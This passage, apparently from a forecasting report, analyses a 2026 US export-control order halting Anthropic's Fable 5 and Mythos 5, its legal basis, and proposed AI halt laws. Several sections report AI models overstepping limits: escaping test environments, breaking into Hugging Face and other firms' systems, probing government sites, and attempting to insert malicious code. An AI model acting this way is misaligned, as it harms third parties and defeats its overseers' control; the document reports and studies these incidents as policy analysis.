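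Allied governments lost access as well. South Korea's internet security agency and several of the country's largest companies had joined Glasswing only ten days before the order, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. The European Commission had also just gained access to Anthropic's latest models. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control.

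Such reactions were awkward for an administration trying to sell American AI to its allies. Trump had created a programme for this in July 2025, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the administration on AI, found it absurd that the government would export advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain.

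Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month. In response to the ban, FutureSearch cut its pessimistic estimate of the company's post-listing value from $750 billion to $627 billion, though its central estimate rose slightly for unrelated reasons.

Both supporters and sceptics of AI regulation criticised the order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is wary of regulation, predicted companies would start competing for political favours instead of customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports regulation, objected to "political favouritism" and impulsive decisions, according to The Star's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI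 board member, thought export controls were the wrong tool because they kept allies from using the models for defence.

The order's defenders included Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, who had strongly opposed AI regulation until shortly before. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. He said that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). This is unfair to a company that was trying to be candid about a real danger, but it is hard to fault as a prediction of how officials behave, since they can use a developer's own warnings as grounds for an order against it.

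People close to the affair disagreed about how other companies would react. One told Axios that the government now had a de facto licensing system, because "companies will not screw with the White House". A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government expected developers to become less willing to cooperate, since Anthropic had let the government test its models and lost them anyway. If companies stop sharing models before release, officials are more likely to discover problems after the public has started using the models, as they did with Fable 5.

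## The legal basis of the June 2026 order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a specific company that it needs an export licence for certain transactions, even if the published rules don't require one.

This lets officials act quickly, because BIS doesn't have to draft a general rule, invite comments or tell the public. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't require their formal sign-off, according to S&P Global (2026).

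Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS had mostly used such letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule. Lutnick's letter was far broader. It required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and it applied until further notice.

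Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The statute behind the rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows up to 20 years in prison for an individual who wilfully breaks them. A company that considers such a letter unlawful could ignore it and argue the point later, but its executives would risk prison, so most companies would comply first, as Anthropic did.

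### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on a statute about emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The statute, section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, lets the commerce secretary control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Its possible interim controls include "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what Lutnick did. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

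But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process that must involve several departments and include a period for public comment. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American developers, and whether the controls would work. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and there is no public sign that it had gone through this process.

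A court might accept that the word "interim" implies speed, but the most natural reading of the statute is that officials can hurry the control, not the decision about what counts as an emerging technology. When setting the level of control, the secretary must also consider the likely users and existing lists of restricted countries. That process seems unlikely to produce the same rule for Canada and North Korea.

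The regulation is section 744.22(b) of the export rules. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will support military intelligence in certain countries. These are China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few heavily sanctioned states such as Iran, and the bodies covered include Russia's GRU. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this kind of use but didn't explain which military-intelligence activities the models would support.

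The regulation covers diversion, in which an item reaches a forbidden user through someone else. A Chinese agency could use a Canadian's account, so a restriction limited to Chinese customers might not stop it. Mayer Brown considers the fear of foreign military intelligence reasonable, given reports of the models' hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for extending the rule to every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. If the mere possibility of diversion were enough, BIS could use a rule about a handful of countries to control sales to all of them, and the words "specific exports" would mean very little.

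BIS reviews licence applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, so Lutnick was telling Anthropic to apply for a licence that his officials would normally refuse. The models became available again because he removed the licence requirement.

### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through a doctrine called the *deemed export*. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

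Suppose a factory in Ohio makes jet-engine blades, and BIS requires a licence to send the recipe for their coating to India. The factory hires an Indian engineer on a work visa. If her manager emails her the recipe, the email legally counts as an export to India and needs a licence, even though the file never leaves Ohio. If she later becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the manager can send it without a licence, because BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents as well as citizens. If she becomes a Canadian citizen instead, the rule for Canada applies. The factory never needs a licence to let her fly on an aircraft with those engines, since a passenger learns nothing about the coating.

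Lutnick's letter treated every foreign nationality alike, so the engineer's country did not matter. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, which meant Anthropic had to distinguish them from Americans. An internet address usually shows a user's location but not their nationality, and Americans lost access to the models as a result. If Lutnick had restricted only access from abroad, Anthropic could probably have blocked other countries and kept serving the United States, much as OpenAI blocked Italy in 2023.

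BIS was partly responsible for the missing nationality checks. In an opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) wrote that a provider was "not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". A company that followed this advice had little reason to build the checks it would have needed on 12 June.

The 26 June letter avoided the problem for Mythos 5 by exempting approved organisations and "their foreign national employees", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic then had to know only which organisation a user worked for.

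### Does using a model export it?

The main legal objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They type a prompt and get an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. That makes the customers more like the passenger than the engineer with the recipe.

BIS had long taken a similar view of other cloud services. It reasoned in 2009 that someone who rents out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied this reasoning to programs that customers run on a remote server without downloading them, and found "no export of software".

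Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A company can therefore usually give a finished program to a foreigner in Chicago without exporting it, and it would be odd if letting the same person use that program remotely counted as an export.

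The cloud opinions are somewhat weaker than they look. BIS wrote them in reply to particular requests and warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The 2009 opinion concerned companies that rented out raw computing power and couldn't see what their customers ran. Anthropic supplies the dangerous ability itself and monitors how people use its models. BIS could reasonably have decided that AI models needed a different rule, but cloud companies had relied on its opinions for years, and a private letter to one firm was a poor way to announce the change.

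The best reply on the government's behalf is that the model's output can itself be an export of technology. If Fable 5 gives a user in Moscow working code for breaking into a network, that code has crossed a border even though the weights have not. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for cyberattack tools. BIS left room for this argument in 2014, when it wrote that cloud use might involve an export of technology even without an export of software.

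Lutnick's letter doesn't fit that theory very well. It named the two models but no kind of answer, and no controlled item that an answer might help someone build. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could, and the public evidence about Amazon's jailbreak mostly supports Anthropic. The theory would better support an order to block certain answers.

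Another possible reply is that users can copy a model through its answers. In *distillation*, someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted its models' abilities this way. If users can eventually copy a model by questioning it, giving them access over time might amount to a transfer of technology.

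Harvard Law Review responds that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the definition of a deemed export excludes object code. Distillation also takes a huge number of queries, so it could justify limiting everyone's queries or barring suspect laboratories, but it is a weak reason to cut off a programmer in Toronto. Every leading American model carries the same risk, and no other company is known to have received such a letter.

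### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would have given BIS the missing power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce control a foreign person's use of an American item over a network if the secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Policy Soup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* recorded that it was still with the Senate's banking committee in August.

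Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the House committee on competition with China praised the bill as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using AI chips through cloud services. The bill's wording is broad enough to cover models too. It applies to a foreign person who connects to an item from a different location, so it would probably cover the French student in Chicago if the server were in Oregon.

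Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is fair evidence of what people in Washington believed in January, but it doesn't settle what the 2018 Act means. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and only one chamber had passed this one. If it becomes law, a future order will be much easier to defend in court. It may not make an order much more likely, since Lutnick acted without it.

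Commerce did restrict some remote access to chips, though not to models, through a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described the rule as closing a loophole.

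The rule depends on a conventional export, because the chips physically move. BIS did not have to argue that renting out a computer is itself an export, as it would have had to for Fable 5. This could be a quiet retreat from the June theory, but it could equally be the obvious way to regulate hardware. In either case, the rule does not change the legal question about models.

### The lawsuit, the questions and the testimony

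The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose drafting and case-management software for lawyers relied on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company sued in Washington on 23 June and said it would seek a preliminary order against enforcement, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In its complaint, the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

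Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. Legion would have had a hard time in court because the Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. It would have had to show that Lutnick had no power at all to issue the order or had violated the Constitution. Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon, did not join the case and said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter.

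Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped its case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the real issue was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court had decided that question by early December 2026. A halt of 18 days will usually end before a judge can rule on it, since such cases can take years. Daniel Bernstein took more than four years to win his appeal over encryption.

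On 18 June four members of Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers within eight days. Their *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asked whether the department had followed the process for identifying an emerging technology, and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. It also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would persuade officials to restore access.

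Kessler said at the July hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He is probably right about the military-intelligence regulation, which doesn't mention such a review. But the emerging-technology statute depends on an interagency process, so his testimony undermines one of the two powers Lutnick cited, unless the government had identified these models earlier.

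Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards on Fable 5. CAISI's testers may have been more worried about what the model could do without those safeguards, but Kessler gave no details.

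According to S&P Global, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict companies' models if they don't cooperate with the voluntary testing in Trump's June executive order. He evidently believes that BIS still has this power after the dispute, and officials can use it again because no judge has rejected the theory behind it.

### Powers the government did not use

BIS could have added models to its published control list. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS has not yet decided how to classify permanently. Officials would have had to state which technical features worried them, and the same threshold would have applied to every developer, which would have addressed much of the complaint about favouritism. But listing would have taken longer than an afternoon, and it would not have settled whether using a listed model remotely is an export.

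The list already had an entry for model weights, left over from a Biden-era rule that BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. The November chip rule removed the entry. Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as exportable technology, but Rozenshtein observes that controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including those who could fix the safeguards.

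Sanctions law is better suited to restricting remote use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers many kinds of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. But the president would have had to connect the order to a declared national emergency, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Congress has also barred the president from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

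That exemption also limits section 4817, which the commerce secretary can't use on any technology covered by the sanctions exemptions. Harvard Law Review nonetheless presents the exemption as a weakness of sanctions that the export rules don't share. Legion's complaint argued that Fable's output was informational material, an argument that could therefore have weakened the June letter as well.

The government also has rules on foreign technology suppliers under Executive Order 13873 of 2019. They are meant to keep products from hostile countries out of American networks, so they are very poorly suited to restricting an American company's sales abroad. They would work much better for an order against a Chinese model in the United States, so a forecaster asked about DeepSeek should consider them before export controls.

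The State Department's munitions rules, which once covered encryption, apply to defence services as well as weapons. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions them as a possible authority over AI. Under these rules, officials might not have needed to call each use of the model a technology export, but they would have had to treat a product with hundreds of millions of users as military equipment.

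BIS could also restrict what Americans do for dangerous customers, without having to prove that anything was exported. This power came close to covering the danger Lutnick described. In a 2009 opinion, BIS warned that even a cloud service outside the export rules could break the law if the provider knew it would directly help someone make missiles or chemical or biological weapons. In January 2021, BIS announced that it was also implementing controls on Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence. These limits would have supported an order to keep the GRU away from Fable 5, but they would have been little use to officials who wanted the whole model offline that evening.

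## Restrictions by request, and incidents that brought no order

A forecaster can't tell from a single halt which of its features mattered. In the earlier medicines example, the forecaster could not judge the significance of an emergency meeting without also counting the meetings about drugs that stayed on sale. Forecasting AI halts likewise requires counting the occasions when officials had a plausible reason to halt a model, and probably some legal means, but did not.

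In the months after the June order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, which is more harm than anyone has traced to the Fable 5 jailbreak. By early December 2026, no halt order over any of these incidents had been made public.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security ten days before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that the White House had pulled an earlier version just before its planned release, and that the final text lacked some parts that industry had opposed.

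The remaining measures for AI developers were voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which a developer could ask whether its new model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide, using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. The 30 days end with the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often describe them instead as a wait before public release.

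The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Companies and agencies would use it to avoid scanning the same code twice, confirm the flaws they found and decide which to patch first.

Nothing in the executive order lets an official block a release. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause withholds a new power but removes no existing one, so it is weaker than the bar on licensing that White House officials later cited it as. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact. Lutnick relied on existing authority when he wrote to Anthropic, and Washington had stopped a model within a fortnight of the order.

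### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies.

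Accounts differ on how much say officials had over those companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios reported that the government had approved the partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives OpenAI's description of the process, in which the company sent names and officials gave feedback. Officials may be able to keep a company off such a list through feedback alone, without formal power to remove it.

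Officials were worried about hacking, although OpenAI rated the model below its own "critical" threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Roytburg and Nolan judged it slightly behind Mythos 5. Officials can evidently make a request on less evidence than they would want for an order, since they don't have to defend a request in court.

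OpenAI agreed because it considered this the "strongest path to broader availability", but it wrote that the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement with the words "Bad news", as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

Axios reported that CAISI ran more tests and that OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. By contrast, Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days, and its users had lost a model they already relied on.

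A week later CNBC reported that officials were now dictating which companies could use the newest models. The version republished by ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), attributes the claim to two unnamed people. One of them said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for the partners in their cybersecurity programmes. CNBC was also told that the new clearinghouse, which the government had launched that week as Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of these decisions. But the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) covers only finding and patching flaws, not access to models.

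A White House official denied the report and told CNBC that the government doesn't approve companies' releases. The White House had earlier told Axios the same thing about GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* treated the official position as false, but it relied on CNBC's sources, so it added no independent evidence.

The two accounts may describe the same conversations. The executive order provides for officials and developers to choose partners together, and a company that drops every name officials dislike is making its own decision while also following instructions. After GPT-5.6, CNBC's version seems closer to how things worked in practice, though two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a word as strong as "dictating".

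### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already edited a draft, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On 4 August the White House showed the framework to more than a dozen companies at a closed meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to it.

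People who heard the briefings described them to Axios. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. No single office is in charge of the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

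The limit on employees amounts to a partial development halt of up to a month, which companies would accept without any order.

Officials left open-weight models out of the framework, which states that nothing in it restricts them after release. On the day of the meeting, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Review before release would be most useful for these models, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards, but the framework will probably lead to few requests about them.

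By 10 September the White House had still not published the text of its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Gao (2026) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calling the framework a system of "soft compliance". She thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

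### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. The models obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI's customers lost nothing. The company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the models first got into Hugging Face's systems. It then quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs.

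Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, an official said in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress proposed new shutdown powers that week. A week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of his company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), so he evidently didn't expect an order.

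An order would have had little to stop, because OpenAI had never offered the main model to the public and had isolated it by the time officials could have asked. Hugging Face, the victim, wasn't demanding action either. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. The export rules that Lutnick had used concern foreigners' access, which had nothing to do with this breach. The June executive order did direct prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but a prosecution punishes someone afterwards and doesn't halt the model.

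This explanation is incomplete, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July, also took part in the breach. The breach gave any officials who wanted to restrict Sol a reason to do so, and they could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter on the same doubtful legal theory.

Politics probably helped hold them back. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Another sudden shutdown would have made the diplomats' job much harder. Two weeks after the disclosure, Cairncross argued that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be out of date within 48 hours. He wanted companies and officials to share information and respond to incidents together, roughly as they had in this case.

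### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. It found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three hadn't noticed. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. People quoted in Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* said the model had breached an unnamed company and changed some of its internal systems. Google's models had entered three companies' systems during tests in May, before Fable 5 went on sale, but Google confirmed this only months later, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

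Britain's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in tests of agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. The agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, Nextgov reported. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. The institute found no resulting harm.

The public response in Washington came mostly from Congress. Two days after Meta's confirmation, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) released a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. The letter urged the government not to wait for "a more consequential incident". The administration continued with its voluntary framework, and Anthropic and Meta attended the meeting on 4 August.

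No order followed, probably partly because the damage was limited. The tests had also finished before the public heard about them, and the companies confirmed the breaches themselves. It may also have mattered that so many developers had the same problem, since an "is informed" letter to Meta alone would have raised the question of why OpenAI and Google hadn't received one.

### Pauses and a withheld model

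OpenAI had already paused one pre-release model in July, after the model left a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In August the company paused some of its training for two weeks. In its account of the Hugging Face breach, published that month, OpenAI linked its stricter safeguards to both the breach and the abilities of its next model, Astra. It also promised to slow capability growth when safeguards needed to catch up.

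OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents probed US government websites. Reports of the incident don't establish any lasting damage. Although the government was a target this time, no order became public. OpenAI had already done what an order would have required, and officials have no well-established power to stop an American company from training a model. They could have used export rules to keep OpenAI's foreign employees away from the model, but that would have been disruptive without addressing the danger.

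On 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, citing safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google acted as a precaution rather than in response to known harm, much as Anthropic did when it held back its first Mythos model in April. Because Google had not released the model publicly, officials had no public access to cut off. They may have influenced the decision, since the August framework invites companies to show them such models in advance, but no public evidence shows that they did.

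### Does cooperation prevent orders?

One explanation for all these cases is that companies remove the need for an order when they act first or comply when asked. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom as soon as officials asked in early June, and received no order. When officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 about a week later, it argued and received an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 on request and also received no order.

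A generous count gives nine cases of cooperation: those two requests, the test breaches at four companies, OpenAI's pauses in August and September, and Argon. None led to a known order, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of an order after cooperation at (0 + 1) / (9 + 2), or about 9%. The one refusal led to an order, so the same rule puts the chance after a refusal at (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%. The 67% is far less reliable, since one more refusal that brought no order would lower it to 50%.

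A different weakness of the 9% is that in seven of the nine cases, no official is publicly known to have asked the company for anything. Cooperation can remove the need for an order only if officials were otherwise prepared to issue one, and there is no sign that they were after the Hugging Face breach. Without those seven cases, the test includes only two requests that companies accepted and one that Anthropic resisted. All three fit the explanation, but they are too few to establish much.

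The other companies were cooperating before the June order, though fear of similar treatment may have given them another reason to do so. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), published in early May, people at leading AI companies said they were working with the White House, which Axios attributed partly to a wish "to avoid more draconian steps". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to government testing. The order made the existing threat of such steps more believable. Lutnick kept that threat in place for Anthropic, writing on 30 June that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

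The most useful comparison is between two incidents at Anthropic. In June, officials forced its models offline over a jailbreak with no known victims. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems, but officials did not force them offline. Its relations with the Pentagon were no better by July, so hostility alone can't explain the difference. The danger in June also came from what strangers might do with a model on public sale, while the July breaches happened in tests. And Anthropic had resisted in June, whereas it reported itself in July.

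One case can't separate the effects of those two changes, though the other incidents help a little. Officials asked for limits on GPT-5.6 when it was about to reach the public, although it had harmed nobody. They are not known to have asked for anything after the Hugging Face breach, which did have a victim. That suggests they intervene mainly over what outsiders could do with a powerful model. Whether the intervention remains a request then seems to depend on cooperation. This is a reason for forecasters to give laboratory accidents less weight than the headlines would suggest, at least while the damage stays small, since no breach in this record shut down anything like a hospital or a power grid.

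### Orders that outsiders might not see

These counts cover only orders that became public. An "is informed" letter goes privately to one company, and the June letter became public because Anthropic announced it and customers lost access. Customers would see no effect from a letter about an unreleased model, or about foreign employees' access to one.

The framework is also unpublished, and the tests that decide which models it covers are classified. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A company could present a restriction as its own choice when a binding letter required it.

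There is no evidence that such a letter exists. OpenAI complained publicly about a mere request, which suggests that companies will often speak up when officials restrict them. A secret order to withdraw a popular model is very unlikely, because millions of people would notice the withdrawal even if nobody explained it. No orders against unreleased models are known, but there may have been secret ones. Forecasting questions about unreleased models should therefore be about whether an order becomes public by a given date, since nobody could resolve a question about whether one exists.

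## Laws and bills that would let a government halt a model

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stopped Fable 5 with export rules that were not written for chatbots. Article 93 of the AI Act already gives the European Union a power meant for AI models, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. China mostly acts earlier, by deciding which chatbots companies may release to the public.

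| Law or bill | Who decides | Finding needed | Speed | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Normally after ten working days' notice, sooner if urgent | None | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill, July 2026 text) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | As soon as the company receives the order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing inside the department, then a federal court |
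| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland security secretary | Deaths, damage or loss of control | Emergency order | None mentioned by its sponsor | None mentioned by its sponsor |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Nobody, since the ban is automatic | Developer has not taken part in government testing | Automatic | Until the developer complies | No special route |
| Chinese registration (in force) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Service fails a security assessment | Before launch | None | Administrative review or a lawsuit |

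### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to meet its ordinary duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Before the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, its AI Office must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a *systemic risk*. A systemic risk is roughly a large-scale danger to health, safety, security, basic rights or society from the most capable models. The Act attaches no such condition to withdrawal, although withdrawal is the most drastic measure on the list. A court would probably still expect the Commission to show that a milder measure would not have worked, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

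The AI Office would normally start a case by demanding documents. If those weren't enough, it could consult a board of member states, then test the model and ask for access to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending a formal alert. The office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. The dialogue is optional, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency.

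The company usually gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. Anthropic and the US government settled their dispute over Fable 5 in 18 days, so in a similar Article 93 case the company might well repair the model before any withdrawal began.

The Act caps fines at 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion for ignoring the Commission. Few companies would want to pay that to keep one model on sale, particularly if they could release a safer version within weeks.

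Article 93 reaches only the EU market, and the Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on sale, so it can't be used to halt development. An order would therefore most likely block a model in the 27 EU countries, which is closer to Italy's block on ChatGPT than to the worldwide withdrawal of Fable 5.

Enforcement began in August 2026, but models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, did not change Article 93. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used that article.

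### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but complained that it didn't make clear what would happen if a company's precautions proved inadequate. The draft contained no emergency power to stop a model. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill that included one.

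Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices.

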